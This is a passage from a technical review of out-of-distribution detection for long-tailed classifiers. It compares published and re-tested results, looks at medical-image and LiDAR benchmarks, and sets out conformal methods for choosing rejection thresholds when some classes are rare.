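The re-test is a preprint, and its main tables don't report the variation between training runs. Its outlier sets for CIFAR follow a different benchmark from SC-OOD, so the figures can't go into the main table. Some of the models also did far worse than in their original papers. For three methods trained with auxiliary outliers, the next table compares the published AUROC and the best AUROC that any of the six scores achieved in the re-test.

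| Method | CIFAR10-LT, published | CIFAR10-LT, re-test | CIFAR100-LT, published | CIFAR100-LT, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATT | 91.62 | 86.25 | 76.25 | 81.41 |
| COCL | 93.28 | 89.75 | 78.25 | 73.46 |
| EAT | 92.87 | 79.57 | 75.45 | 68.04 |

The results for COCL and EAT dropped partly because the six detection scores do not include the one these methods use, the probability of the outlier classes. COCL's accuracy was within 1.5 points of the published figure on both datasets, which suggests that the model was sound and that the six scores did not capture what it had learned. AdaptOD's accuracy with auxiliary outliers, however, was 57.57% on CIFAR10-LT, against 84.09% for the plain classifier. Something probably went wrong in training or in the way the common procedure used the model, so its poor detection results are weak evidence about the method.

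The same limits apply to the re-test's most surprising result, that training with auxiliary outliers lowered AUROC in six of eight comparisons between the best scores with and without them. The exceptions were COCL and EAT on CIFAR10-LT, which gained 13 and 11 points. In the main table, by contrast, outlier exposure scores 17 points above MSP on CIFAR10-LT. The re-test leaves out the outlier-class scores that two of its four methods depend on, so it is weak evidence against auxiliary outliers, though better evidence that they don't help automatically.

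### What training costs

The plain classifier has the highest efficiency score on both CIFAR datasets. But the score is AUROC divided by training time, which nearly guarantees that the fastest model ranks first. AUROC can at most double, from 50% for random guessing to 100% for perfect detection, while training time varied by a factor of 16. A detector that guesses at random would outscore the plain classifier if it trained in half the time. On ImageNet-100-LT, the plain classifier also scores highest, with 2.42 against 1.04 for PASCL, even though its AUROC is 25 points lower.

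The training times are more useful than the combined score. On CIFAR100-LT, COCL took less than twice as long to train as the plain classifier. On ImageNet-100-LT with auxiliary outliers, it took 3.7 times as long and reached 81.45% with HPM. PATT had almost the same result there (81.04%) but took about 36 times as long. EAT was the slowest method on CIFAR, and its AUROC in the re-test doesn't justify the extra training time, although it might have been higher with EAT's own score.

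These ratios also depend on the code and the number of epochs. DARL took about four times as long as the plain classifier on CIFAR10-LT and seven times as long on CIFAR100-LT, although the two training sets are of similar size. If a model is trained only once, a factor of 12 may not matter for small images, where training takes an hour. It matters more when someone has to repeat the training for several settings or whenever new classes are added.

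### Choosing a method

For a finished model trained without auxiliary outliers, the scores to compute are energy and, if the labelled training images are available, HPM. HPM did better than energy on most of these models. For a model trained with outliers, energy or MSP is the safer starting point. If the model has an outlier class, the score should be that class's probability, computed from calibrated logits.

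When retraining is impossible, a few auxiliary images can still help to choose between two scores, which is less risky than fitting a new score to the images. Another option is PATT's test-time correction, which also improved an existing outlier-exposure model.

When retraining is possible but there are no suitable outliers, a plain classifier with logit adjustment and HPM is the baseline to beat. PATT improved on it by about four points on both CIFAR datasets but took 12 to 13 times as long to train. PASCL improved on it by one point on CIFAR100-LT and three on CIFAR10-LT, and took about five times as long to train. The plain classifier may fall much further behind on larger images, so it is worth training it for longer and checking its accuracy before trying a specialised loss.

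COCL is a sensible first choice among methods that train from scratch when retraining is possible and auxiliary outliers are available. It had the highest published AUROC of any single method on the two CIFAR datasets and trains quickly, and Miao and colleagues showed separately that it improves detection for tail classes. Adding ImOOD to COCL raised AUROC by only about 0.3 points on CIFAR, but by two points on ImageNet-LT.

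A suitable pretrained network may matter more than any of these losses. Udayangani and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks with auxiliary outliers. With MSP as the score, these networks had a higher AUROC than every method in the main table on both CIFAR datasets, but a lower one than COCL and PATT on ImageNet-LT. The likely overlap between the pretraining data and one of the CIFAR outlier sets may account for part of the advantage on CIFAR.

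Reported scores for the same method can differ by four points or more between papers, so a lead smaller than that is a poor reason to choose one method over another. Readers would learn more from training the two best candidates in the same code, on their own classes, than from another published table.

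## Tests on medical images and driving data

The comparisons so far mostly use CIFAR and ImageNet, where researchers made classes rare by deleting images. Medical and driving datasets add difficulties that often come with rarity in practice. A rare disease can look like a mild case of a common one, and a distant cyclist returns only a few points to a laser scanner. However, researchers still set the imbalance ratio by hand in the broadest medical test.

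### MARVEL on retinal, skin and tissue images

Anudeep and Sundaresan tested MARVEL on retinal photographs (RFMiD), magnified images of skin lesions (ISIC2019) and images of stained slices of bowel tissue (NCT-CRC). They adjusted each training set to an imbalance ratio of 50, so the class sizes differ from those a hospital would see.

| Dataset | Training images | Known classes | Images in smallest class | Classes held out as outliers |
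|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFMiD | 846 | 16 | 4 | 24 eye conditions |
| ISIC2019 | 6,585 | 6 | 72 | moles and a skin cancer |
| NCT-CRC | 15,555 | 6 | 170 | normal tissue, debris, background |

The ratio does not show how much the datasets differ in the number of images they have for rare classes. A network can learn something about a tissue type from 170 images, but four photographs of an eye condition are hardly enough to train on.

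Some of the outlier classes, as listed, overlap with known classes. In RFMiD, optic disc edema is a known class and papilledema is an outlier, but papilledema is optic disc edema caused by raised pressure in the skull. The published class list for ISIC2019 includes melanoma as both a known class and an outlier. One of the two entries is probably a mistake for squamous cell carcinoma, the dataset's remaining category. If the list is correct, part of the test is impossible because melanoma images would count as both known and outlier.

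#### Three experts for the known classes

MARVEL has one network that computes features and four small classifiers, called experts, that use them. Three of the experts have an output for each known class and one more for outliers, as COCL does. They differ in the strength $\tau$ of the logit adjustment in their training loss, which is 0, 1 or 2. With ideal training, the logits of each expert satisfy

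$$e^{\ell_c(x)} \propto \pi_c^{\,1-\tau}\, p(x\mid c)$$

The expert with $\tau=0$ favours common classes in proportion to their share of the training data, the one with $\tau=1$ treats all classes equally, and the one with $\tau=2$ favours rare classes as strongly as the first favours common ones. For example, if an image fits a common class and a rare class equally well, and the common class has 50 times as many training images, the three experts give the rare class probabilities of 2%, 50% and 98% respectively.

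MARVEL averages the experts' probabilities to choose a class. With two classes and ideal experts, the average always picks the same class as the $\tau=1$ expert alone, because the biases of the other two cancel. Any benefit in that case must come from imperfect training, for example because three different losses shape the shared features. In practice, going from one expert to three raised AUROC from about 86% to 91% on RFMiD, from 80% to 88% on ISIC2019 and from 89% to 92% on NCT-CRC. Adding a fourth expert lowered it by two to five points.

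The logits come from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which PATT also uses:

$$\ell_c(z) = \log\frac{Z(\kappa_c)}{Z(\lVert \kappa_c\mu_c + z\rVert)}$$

This is the logarithm of PATT's similarity term $M_c$ with a temperature of 1, so the loss of the $\tau=1$ expert is PATT's contrastive loss with an outlier class added. When Anudeep and Sundaresan replaced these logits with the simpler cosine-based ones from earlier work, AUROC fell from 91.4% to 83.0% on RFMiD but only from 89.1% to 88.9% on NCT-CRC.

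Implementations of the formula should include a scaling factor. Without one, features of length one give logits between −1 and 1, so no probability could exceed 32% with the 17 outputs needed for RFMiD.

#### The outlier expert

The fourth expert is a single linear layer that only separates in-distribution images from auxiliary outliers. The detection score gives it half of the weight:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tau=0}^{2} p^{(\tau)}_{K+1}(x) + p_{\text{out}}(x)\right]$$

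Here $p^{(\tau)}_{K+1}$ is the probability an expert assigns to its outlier class, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the outlier expert's estimate. Removing the outlier expert lowered AUROC by 9 to 11 points.

Anudeep and Sundaresan argue that the outlier expert has no class imbalance, since each batch contains as many auxiliary outliers as in-distribution images. But the classes within the in-distribution half are still imbalanced, unless they balanced those too. A retinal condition with four images would make up about 0.5% of that half, and by the odds formula the outlier expert should score it as less familiar than a common condition. The effect may be small here because the auxiliary outliers are everyday photographs from ImageNet, which don't resemble retinal images. For the same reason, the outlier expert learns very little about what separates a rare disease from a new one.

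#### Results by type of outlier

The tests cover five types of outlier. The first three are the held-out classes, everyday photographs from the COCO collection, and test images that Anudeep and Sundaresan corrupted with noise, heavy blur, extreme compression or missing pixels. The other two are sets of other medical images. The closer set has wide-angle retinal photographs, smartphone pictures of skin lesions, and images of lung tissue with a different stain. The more distant set has cross-sectional retinal scans and images of foot ulcers and cervical smears.

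In the table, "missed outliers" is the percentage of outliers that MARVEL accepts when it accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Anudeep and Sundaresan call this FPR95, which Wang and colleagues define the opposite way.

| Outliers | AUROC, RFMiD | AUROC, ISIC2019 | AUROC, NCT-CRC | Missed, RFMiD | Missed, ISIC2019 | Missed, NCT-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes | 59.85 | 54.04 | 69.18 | 91.15 | 94.68 | 83.93 |
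| Corrupted images | 95.75 | 96.39 | 94.77 | 13.85 | 16.33 | 22.55 |
| Other medical, closer | 99.85 | 98.78 | 97.07 | 0.52 | 3.45 | 18.90 |
| Other medical, more distant | 100.00 | 86.95 | 92.58 | 0.00 | 49.78 | 56.09 |
| Everyday photographs | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average | 91.09 | 87.23 | 90.49 | 21.11 | 32.85 | 36.49 |

Random guessing would miss 95% of outliers at this threshold. MARVEL does barely better on the held-out skin lesions, and it misses nine out of ten new eye conditions. Its good averages come from the other four types of outlier. Its perfect results on everyday photographs are unsurprising because it trained on such photographs as outliers.

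Rejecting a corrupted image of a known disease is a false alarm by the definition used here. So is rejecting some of the smartphone pictures, which include skin cancers similar to those in the training data.

The next table compares averages over the five types.

| Method | AUROC, RFMiD | AUROC, ISIC2019 | AUROC, NCT-CRC | Missed, RFMiD | Missed, ISIC2019 | Missed, NCT-CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
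| OE | 70.77 | 67.87 | 72.44 | 73.80 | 82.12 | 78.84 |
| PATT | 75.61 | 66.09 | 71.19 | 70.10 | 93.53 | 98.20 |
| EAT | 72.19 | 79.32 | 83.10 | 83.30 | 63.89 | 73.39 |
| PASCL | 79.09 | 80.94 | 81.60 | 58.49 | 45.34 | 54.00 |
| COCL | 87.38 | 82.31 | 82.19 | 29.56 | 45.87 | 52.05 |
| MARVEL | 91.09 | 87.23 | 90.49 | 21.11 | 32.85 | 36.49 |

Anudeep and Sundaresan report that MARVEL reduced mean FPR95 by 8.45, 13.02 and 36.90 percentage points relative to the method with the second-best AUROC on each dataset. The 36.90-point reduction, on NCT-CRC, is relative to EAT, which missed 73% of outliers. Compared with COCL, which missed 52%, the reduction is 15.6 points. On RFMiD, the held-out conditions account for only 0.65 of the 8.45 points, and nearly all the rest comes from corrupted images and wide-angle photographs.

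Some of the baselines look poorly trained. All the methods used everyday photographs as auxiliary outliers, yet outlier exposure had an AUROC of only 55% on everyday photographs with the ISIC2019 model, and EAT missed 99% of them with the RFMiD model. COCL detected them perfectly on both datasets, so the task is easy and COCL is the more informative comparison. Anudeep and Sundaresan used MARVEL's learning rate, batch size and number of epochs for the other methods where they could, and those settings may not have suited all of them.

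The choice of detection score mattered as much as the choice of method. Anudeep and Sundaresan tested two distance scores on MARVEL's features. On RFMiD, the Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 71.5% and the nearest-neighbour distance gave 69.8%, both about 20 points below MARVEL's own score. This agrees with the earlier finding that distance scores seldom help a model trained with auxiliary outliers.

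#### What happens to rare conditions

Anudeep and Sundaresan report classification accuracy separately for head, middle and tail classes, but do not break down false alarms this way. MARVEL had the highest tail accuracy on all three datasets, reaching about 95% on NCT-CRC, while outlier exposure and PASCL recognised almost none of the tail-class images in RFMiD. MARVEL's accuracy on RFMiD, averaged over classes, was 50.5%, compared with 43.9% for COCL.

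Its ordinary accuracy there was 66.5%. The 16-point difference means the test set has more images of the conditions MARVEL recognises well, presumably the common ones. The pooled detection figures are also weighted towards those conditions, so they could hide frequent rejections of the rarest ones.

### Rare skin conditions as outliers

In an earlier study of skin images, *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021), Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues instead separated known from unknown conditions by number of cases. They used 14,427 cases, each with up to six ordinary photographs, from 17 clinical sites in California and Hawaii, and kept the class sizes as they were. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases became the known classes, and the other 199 conditions, some with a single case, became the outliers. These rare conditions together make up about a fifth of all cases.

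To test whether a detector recognises conditions it has never seen, they divided the rare ones into 68 for training, 66 for validation and 65 for testing. Their method, hierarchical outlier detection (HOD), gives each of the 68 training conditions its own output. The loss combines two levels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) - 0.1\,\log P(g\mid x)$$

The first term rewards predicting the exact condition $y$. The second rewards predicting the case's group $g$, known or outlier, where $P(g\mid x)$ is the total probability of the conditions in that group. The detection score is the total probability of the outlier group, so a new condition can score high even if it matches none of the 68 closely.

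| Method | AUROC (%) | Accuracy on known conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| MSP | 72.1 | 69.1 |
| Outlier exposure with MSP | 72.9 | 68.2 |
| One outlier class | 75.6 | 72.8 |
| 68 outlier classes, exact-condition loss only | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| HOD | 79.4 | 74.0 |

Replacing one outlier class with 68 raised AUROC by 2.7 points, with standard deviations below one point over five runs. This gain is larger than the results for EAT suggested, evidently because real diagnoses carry more information than the artificial labels EAT assigns to its outliers. AUROC also rose with the number of training conditions, from 73.1% with 17 to 77.4% with 34 and 79.4% with all 68, although the number of cases grew at the same time. An ensemble of five HOD models reached 83.0%.

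These figures are far better than MARVEL's on held-out diseases, but the two methods were tested on different datasets and used different auxiliary outliers. HOD's outliers were other rare skin conditions, while MARVEL's were everyday photographs. For a clinic that expects new diseases, a few hundred labelled cases of other rare diseases are probably more useful than a large collection of unrelated images.

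Guha Roy and colleagues blame the Mahalanobis distance's poor result partly on imbalance among the 26 known conditions, some of which have too few cases to estimate a 512-dimensional covariance. They don't report how often the detector rejected cases of the rarer conditions.

Mehta and colleagues also studied skin lesions in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Long-Tailed and Fine-Grained Skin Lesion Images* (2022), where "fine-grained" classes are those that differ only in small details. Their method combines mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, with a learned prototype for each class. According to Anudeep and Sundaresan, this work too treats outlier detection as recognizing new classes.

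#### One patient, two verdicts

Guha Roy and colleagues would treat a skin condition with 40 cases in the dataset as an outlier, so their system would succeed if it declined to answer and referred the patient to a dermatologist. In a long-tailed test on the same data, the condition would be a known class and the same referral would be a false alarm. A detector that referred 80 of 100 such patients would have an 80% detection rate on the first test and an 80% false-alarm rate on the second.

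Whether the classifier should diagnose a rare condition or refer the patient depends on how accurate its diagnosis would be. A referral is safer if the classifier would be right three times in ten, but if it would be right nine times in ten, referring the patient discards a diagnosis that a general practitioner might never have thought of. When rare conditions are treated as outliers, a high AUROC shows that the system can identify cases to refer, but not whether it could have learned to diagnose them.

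HOD's outputs for the 68 rare conditions are named, although the detector ignores the names when it adds up their probabilities. Patients in a real clinic will sometimes have one of these conditions, so the system could refer them and also pass on its best guess at which condition they have.

Guha Roy and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each type of error, and a dermatologist checked the penalties. A wrong diagnosis and a missed outlier each carry a penalty of 1, and an unnecessary referral carries 0.5. By this measure, their best ensemble did best when it caught 92% of the outliers. But outliers made up 44% of the test cases, twice their share of the whole dataset. With fewer outliers, there would be more unnecessary referrals for each one caught, and a less cautious setting would probably give a lower total penalty.

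### Points in a driving scene

A LiDAR scanner on a car measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. A network assigns each point a class, such as road or person. A detector should flag points on objects outside the known classes, such as an armchair in the road. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studies this task without changing the proportions of the classes.

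In driving data, the imbalance comes from the scenes. In SemanticKITTI, a standard driving dataset, vegetation makes up more than a quarter of all points, and the largest four or five classes make up more than half. People, bicycles and motorcyclists often make up less than 1% each. In a recording of over 90 million points from the newer STU dataset, people, traffic signs and bicycles were each below 0.5%. Point counts overstate how much the network can learn about a rare class, because hundreds of points may come from the same pedestrian.

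#### How the learned prior works

The strongest version of the method gives the network one set of outputs for known classes and a second set of equal size for outliers. The basic score is

$$s(x) = \log\frac{\sum_{\text{all}} e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{\text{known}} e^{f_c(x)}} = -\log P(\text{known}\mid x)$$

The learned prior then multiplies this score by a weight $w(x)$:

1. Convert the point's logits into a vector of 16 numbers.
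2. Compare the vector with a table of trainable vectors, one for each network output, and mix the table's entries according to how well they match.
3. Compute $w(x)$ from the vector and the mixture. The weight is always at least 1.

The table is trained with the same loss as the rest of the network and contains no class counts, so "prior" is a loose name for a small module that rescales the score according to the pattern of logits. Since the basic score is never negative, the module can only make a point look more like an outlier. It helps rare classes by raising the scores of true outliers above theirs.

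Li and colleagues create training outliers by deforming the scans. They pick a patch of road, raise some of its points in a smooth random pattern and label the bump as an outlier. They also use points on objects that the dataset leaves unlabelled, such as rubbish bins, but with a softer target because many of these objects are ordinary street furniture. Their main binary loss, as printed, reverses the known points and the outliers and would give known points the high scores, so an implementation should swap them back.

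#### Results on road hazards

The table shows results for the STU test set, in percent. False alarms are the share of known points that the detector flags when it catches 95% of outlier points. Average precision (AP) is the AUPR with outliers as positives.

| Method | AUROC | False alarms | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | 84.53 | 81.49 | 0.95 |
| Ensemble of networks | 86.74 | 58.05 | 5.17 |
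| Energy with learned prior | 99.21 | 3.65 | 53.75 |
| Two sets of outputs with learned prior | 99.26 | 3.30 | 61.31 |

Outliers are so rare in these scans that a detector can have an AUROC of 87% and a precision close to zero. Even the best detector would flag 3.3% of ordinary points when set to catch 95% of outlier points.

The results are weaker for whole objects. After grouping flagged points into objects, the best version found 26% of the hazards in the test set. A hazard counted as found if the overlap exceeded 50%. The 26% figure is closer to what a designer needs because a car has to avoid objects, although a detection with poor overlap can still be a useful warning.

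Tests on the validation set show what the learned prior contributed.

| Score | Correction | AUROC | False alarms | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | none | 98.50 | 4.33 | 56.88 |
| Energy | fixed class prior | 97.99 | 3.72 | 23.87 |
| Energy | Balanced Energy | 98.47 | 3.17 | 57.05 |
| Energy | learned prior | 99.37 | 2.35 | 66.54 |
| Two sets of outputs | none | 99.18 | 3.02 | 58.69 |
| Two sets of outputs | learned prior | 99.53 | 1.43 | 74.24 |

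The best earlier method had an AP of 6.94% on the same data, so it had already achieved most of the improvement without the learned prior. The choice of training outliers mattered more, since AP was 2.09% when unlabelled objects were the only outliers.

The fixed prior, which is the reweighting method of Jiang and colleagues, cut AP by more than half while slightly reducing false alarms. As in the earlier three-class example, it moves confident head-class inputs towards the outliers. In a scene full of vegetation and road, even a small fraction of such points near the top of the ranking could outnumber the true outliers. This explanation is untested, but the result suggests that a correction used on images with an imbalance ratio of 100 may not transfer to data with a far larger ratio.

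Li and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates by class, so it is unknown whether the detector flags cyclists more often than cars. Their results for ordinary recognition give some cause for concern. After the outlier training, overall panoptic quality, which measures how well a network finds and outlines objects, fell only from 60.7% to 59.4% on SemanticKITTI, but for motorcyclists it fell from 25.0% to zero, meaning the network no longer outlined any of them correctly.

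## Setting the rejection threshold

Benchmarks often use the threshold that catches 95% of the test outliers, as in *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning*. The outliers a system will encounter after deployment aren't available in advance, so in practice the threshold has to come from in-distribution inputs. Practitioners usually hold out some labelled examples from training, compute their detection scores and choose a threshold that rejects a small share of them, say 5%. This limits false alarms but not missed outliers.

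The 5% can apply to all held-out examples together, to each predicted class, or to each true class. Depending on this choice, the detector can accept nearly all of a rare class's inputs or almost none.

### One threshold for all inputs

A single threshold can give very different results from class to class. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) sets one threshold on the energy score to accept 95% of in-distribution images, then groups the images by predicted class. It also tests a separate threshold for each predicted class. The table gives percentages, and the figures for missed outliers are averages over many outlier sets.

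| Classifier | Lowest acceptance rate, one threshold | Highest acceptance rate, one threshold | Missed outliers, one threshold | Missed outliers, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 91.2 | 97.6 | 38 | 41 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 83.8 | 100.0 | 73 | 71 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 69.7 | 100.0 | 58 | 66 |

These datasets have equal or nearly equal class sizes, so rates can be uneven even without imbalance. With long-tailed held-out data, the threshold can also reject all of the rarest classes and stay within 5%.

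### One threshold per predicted class

With separate thresholds, the acceptance rate for every predicted class in CIFAR-10 was between 94.9% and 95.0%. These rates are too even for a test on new images, because with about 1,000 images per class, chance alone would typically move each rate by 0.7 points. Guarrera and colleagues probably measured the rates on the same images they used to set the thresholds, so the improvement on new images is likely to be smaller.

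The main difficulty with rare classes is that the classifier mislabels many of their inputs. Suppose a held-out set has 600 automobiles and 10 trucks, the same ratio as in CIFAR10-LT. The classifier labels every automobile correctly but calls six of the trucks automobiles. The automobile threshold can reject 5% of the 606 inputs with that label, or about 30. The six trucks are likely to have some of the most outlier-like scores among them, so all six could be rejected. The detector would then reject 60% of trucks, although no predicted class has a false-alarm rate above 5%.

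Setting the truck threshold on true trucks doesn't solve this if the detector applies it only to inputs labelled as trucks. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021), which tests each image against its predicted class, notes that the false-alarm guarantee has to take the classifier's accuracy into account. If $\varepsilon$ is the chosen level and $\hat y$ the predicted class, the worst case is that the detector rejects every misclassified input:

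$$\text{FA}_y \le \varepsilon + P(\hat y \ne y \mid y)$$

Outlier exposure has a tail accuracy of 20.9% on ImageNet-LT, so the average limit for tail classes at a 5% level would be 84%, which is too high to protect them. Guarrera and colleagues acknowledge that their method struggles when a class has very few examples, but the high limit would remain a problem with any number of examples.

Setting a separate threshold for each predicted class can help catch outliers. The classifier tends to assign missed outliers to head classes, so a stricter threshold for those classes would catch more of them, but it would also reject more of the tail-class inputs that the classifier mistakes for head classes.

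### Testing an input against every class

The true class of a new input is unknown, but the detector can compare the input with every class and reject it only if it fits none. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) does this with conformal prediction, which ranks a new input among held-out examples.

1. For each class $y$, choose a score $s_y(x)$ that is higher the worse $x$ fits the class, such as the distance to the class mean.
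2. Compute this score for the $n_y$ held-out examples $x_i$ of class $y$.
3. For a new input $x$, compute a p-value for each class:

$$p_y(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_y(x_i) \ge s_y(x)\}}{n_y + 1}$$

4. Reject $x$ only if $p_y(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every class.

Suppose there are 39 held-out trucks and two of them are at least as far from the truck mean as the new input. The p-value for trucks is then $3/40 = 7.5\%$, so at a 5% level the detector accepts the input, however badly it fits the other classes. If none of the 39 were as far away, the p-value would be 2.5%, and the detector would reject the input unless its p-value for another class was above 5%.

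The guarantee follows from the ranking. If the new input really is a truck, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks among the new and held-out trucks, so the truck p-value is 5% or less at most 5% of the time. The detector can't reject the input unless that happens, which gives

$$P(\text{reject } x \mid y) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every class } y$$

This holds for any score and any class shares, and it doesn't depend on the predicted label. But it requires that new trucks look like the held-out ones, and that the held-out trucks weren't used to train the network or compute the class means. Training images usually lie closer to their class mean than new images do, so setting the threshold with training images would make it too strict.

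#### The choice of score

The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector with a poor score can still miss most outliers. If $s_y$ is the same for every class, as with energy, the detector rejects an input only when its score exceeds every class's threshold. This is equivalent to one global threshold, set by the class with the most outlier-like held-out scores. It limits false alarms for that class, but the detector accepts every outlier that scores below the threshold. Using the distance to each class's mean as $s_y$ avoids this, because an input must fall within some class's own threshold to be accepted.

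Guan and Tibshirani's method, BCOPS, learns a score for each class by training a binary classifier to separate that class from a batch of unlabelled new inputs. In a simulation with two known classes and a 5% level, it rejected 84% of outliers. A score based on the density of each class rejected 46%, and one that only compared the known classes with each other rejected 20%. BCOPS needs a batch of new inputs before it can score any of them, and the batch should ideally contain the kinds of outliers it has to detect.

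They also tested BCOPS on handwritten digits, with 0 to 5 as the known classes and 6 to 9 as outliers. The average error on known digits stayed within the chosen level, and BCOPS rejected unseen digits better than the other two kinds of score. A second test used network traffic with three known kinds of connection, and unfamiliar attacks made up about 3.5% of the test data. At a level of 0.05%, BCOPS rejected an estimated 95% of the attacks. A p-value that low requires at least 1,999 held-out examples in every class, so these results don't show how the rule performs with rare classes.

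### The price of few held-out examples

With $n$ held-out examples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. A rejection level of 10% therefore requires at least 9 examples, 5% requires 19, and 1% requires 99. If any class has fewer than 19, its p-value can never fall to 5%, so that class accepts every input and a detector with a 5% level rejects nothing.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes the same limit for conformal classifiers that output a set of possible labels. A class with too few examples appears in every set. Guan and Tibshirani's printed cut-off is slightly more lenient than the rule above and would require 39 examples per class to reject anything at a 5% level.

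In CIFAR10-LT, holding out 19 trucks leaves only 31 for training. In CIFAR100-LT, the smallest class has five images altogether, so a 5% level is impossible.

Even with 19 examples, the 5% failure rate is an average over all the held-out sets one might have drawn, a weakness that *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) stresses. The truck test fails a new truck only if it scores higher than all 19 held-out trucks. If those 19 happen to have low scores, the test will fail too many new trucks. The chance that its long-run failure rate exceeds 10% is $0.9^{19} \approx 13.5\%$. With 999 held-out trucks, the rate would almost always lie between 3.6% and 6.4%.

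### Pooling classes and loosening the limit

The simplest way to make the rule usable is to give each class its own level, $\varepsilon_y$. A class with nine held-out examples can use a level of 10% while larger classes stay at 5%, and each class keeps its own guarantee.

Another option is to pool the held-out examples of several rare classes. Five images each of frogs, horses, ships and trucks give 20 scores, each measured against the image's own class, so the smallest possible p-value is 4.8%. The 5% limit then applies to the average false-alarm rate over the four classes, so trucks could have a rate of 20% if the other three had none.

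Ding and colleagues automate the grouping. They describe each class by several quantiles of its held-out scores, cluster classes with similar quantiles, and set the thresholds on separate examples. But at a 5% level, a class with fewer than 19 examples for the clustering step can't join a cluster. It gets the threshold computed from all classes together, so the rarest classes lose the protection of a threshold based on similar classes. In their ImageNet example, a single threshold meant to include the true label 90% of the time did so for 89.8% of all images but only 50.8% of water jugs.

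Classes can also be grouped by a known hierarchy. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) finds that grouping by similar scores suits conformal prediction better, while a hierarchy is easier to interpret. A hierarchy may group rare classes with the wrong ones. For example, it would put trucks with automobiles, which have 60 times as many images in CIFAR10-LT and probably less outlier-like scores.

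#### A limit on the average over classes

Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees*, limit the average error over classes instead of the error for each one. Their method was designed for sets of possible labels, but an input whose true class is in the set can't be rejected, so the limit also applies to false alarms. It works with any score, including energy:

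1. Give each class a weight $w_y$, with the weights adding up to one, and divide it equally among the $n_y$ held-out examples of the class.
2. Reduce the level to allow for the limited number of examples:

$$\varepsilon' = \varepsilon - \max_y \frac{w_y}{n_y}$$

3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the examples above it have a total weight of at most $\varepsilon'$.

With ten equally weighted classes and ten held-out trucks as the smallest group, the reduction is $0.1/10$, or one percentage point, so $\varepsilon'$ is 4%. The rule that tests every class separately would reject nothing here at a 5% level. With 100 equally weighted classes, one held-out image in the smallest class is enough for the same $\varepsilon'$.

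Limiting the average false-alarm rate over classes gives a much weaker guarantee for any one class. With ten classes and a 5% limit, the detector can reject half of all trucks if it has no other false alarms. Larger weights for rare classes strengthen their guarantees. If the five rarest classes, including trucks, each have five times the weight of the others, the maximum rate for trucks falls from 50% to 30%, and $\varepsilon'$ becomes 3.3%. One can also impose two limits, such as one on the average over classes and one on the average over all inputs, by using the more lenient of the two thresholds.

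Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, interpolate between the global threshold and class-specific thresholds. Their guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, and head classes dominate that average.

### How scores change with the reference images

A distance score also depends on which images were used to compute the class means. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how much. They kept the network fixed and redrew the reference images 200 times, sampling with replacement within each class. For every test input, they recorded the standard deviation of its score across the 200 resamples.

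Their detector uses the distance to the nearest class mean, plus a penalty for inputs unusually close to the centre of all the reference data. If $c$ is the nearest class, $n_c$ its number of reference images and $u$ the direction from its mean to the input, then

$$\text{sd}[s(x)] \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c(u)^2}{n_c} + \text{Var}[\text{penalty}]}, \qquad \sigma_c(u)^2 = u^\top \Sigma_c\, u$$

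Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of the class's features, so $\sigma_c(u)$ measures their spread along the line towards the input. The first term is the standard error of the class mean along this line. Redrawing the images moves the mean, but to a first approximation only movement along the line changes the distance. The penalty is zero for most inputs, leaving only the first term, $\sigma_c(u)/\sqrt{n_c}$.

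DermaMNIST, a collection of skin images, has seven classes with between 80 and 4,693 reference images each. The formula explained 92.3% of the variation in the measured standard deviations. When Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count, it explained only 27.6%.

Rare skin conditions may also look different from common ones, so a second test assigned image counts to the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random. At the same imbalance ratio as in DermaMNIST, ignoring the counts lowered the explained variation from 77.6% to 26.1%. When the same classes were fitted with 50 images instead of 400, the standard deviation grew by a median factor of 2.73, close to the 2.83 that the formula predicts. This is strong evidence that the number of images itself matters.

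#### The chance that a decision flips

If scores vary roughly normally from one reference set to another, the chance that a different set would reverse the decision is

$$P(\text{flip}) \approx \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s(x)-t|}{\text{sd}[s(x)]}\right)$$

where $t$ is the threshold and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. In this example, two inputs are equally far from the threshold, and their nearest classes have the same spread. The penalty is zero for both.

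| | Common class | Rare class |
|---|---|---|
| Reference images | 4,693 | 80 |
| Spread towards the input | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.015 | 0.112 |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the decision flips | 0.03% | 33% |

For the rare class, the decision depends largely on which 80 images happened to be available. Halving the standard deviation would take 320 images, four times as many.

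The formula has only been tested directly on this simple detector, and it becomes less accurate below about 30 images per class. Scores that also estimate a covariance, such as HPM, have another source of error. The calculation also treats the threshold as fixed, although a threshold set from a few held-out examples would vary with the examples chosen. A stable decision can still be wrong, as when a detector rejects a truck with every reference set.

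### What to do with rejected inputs

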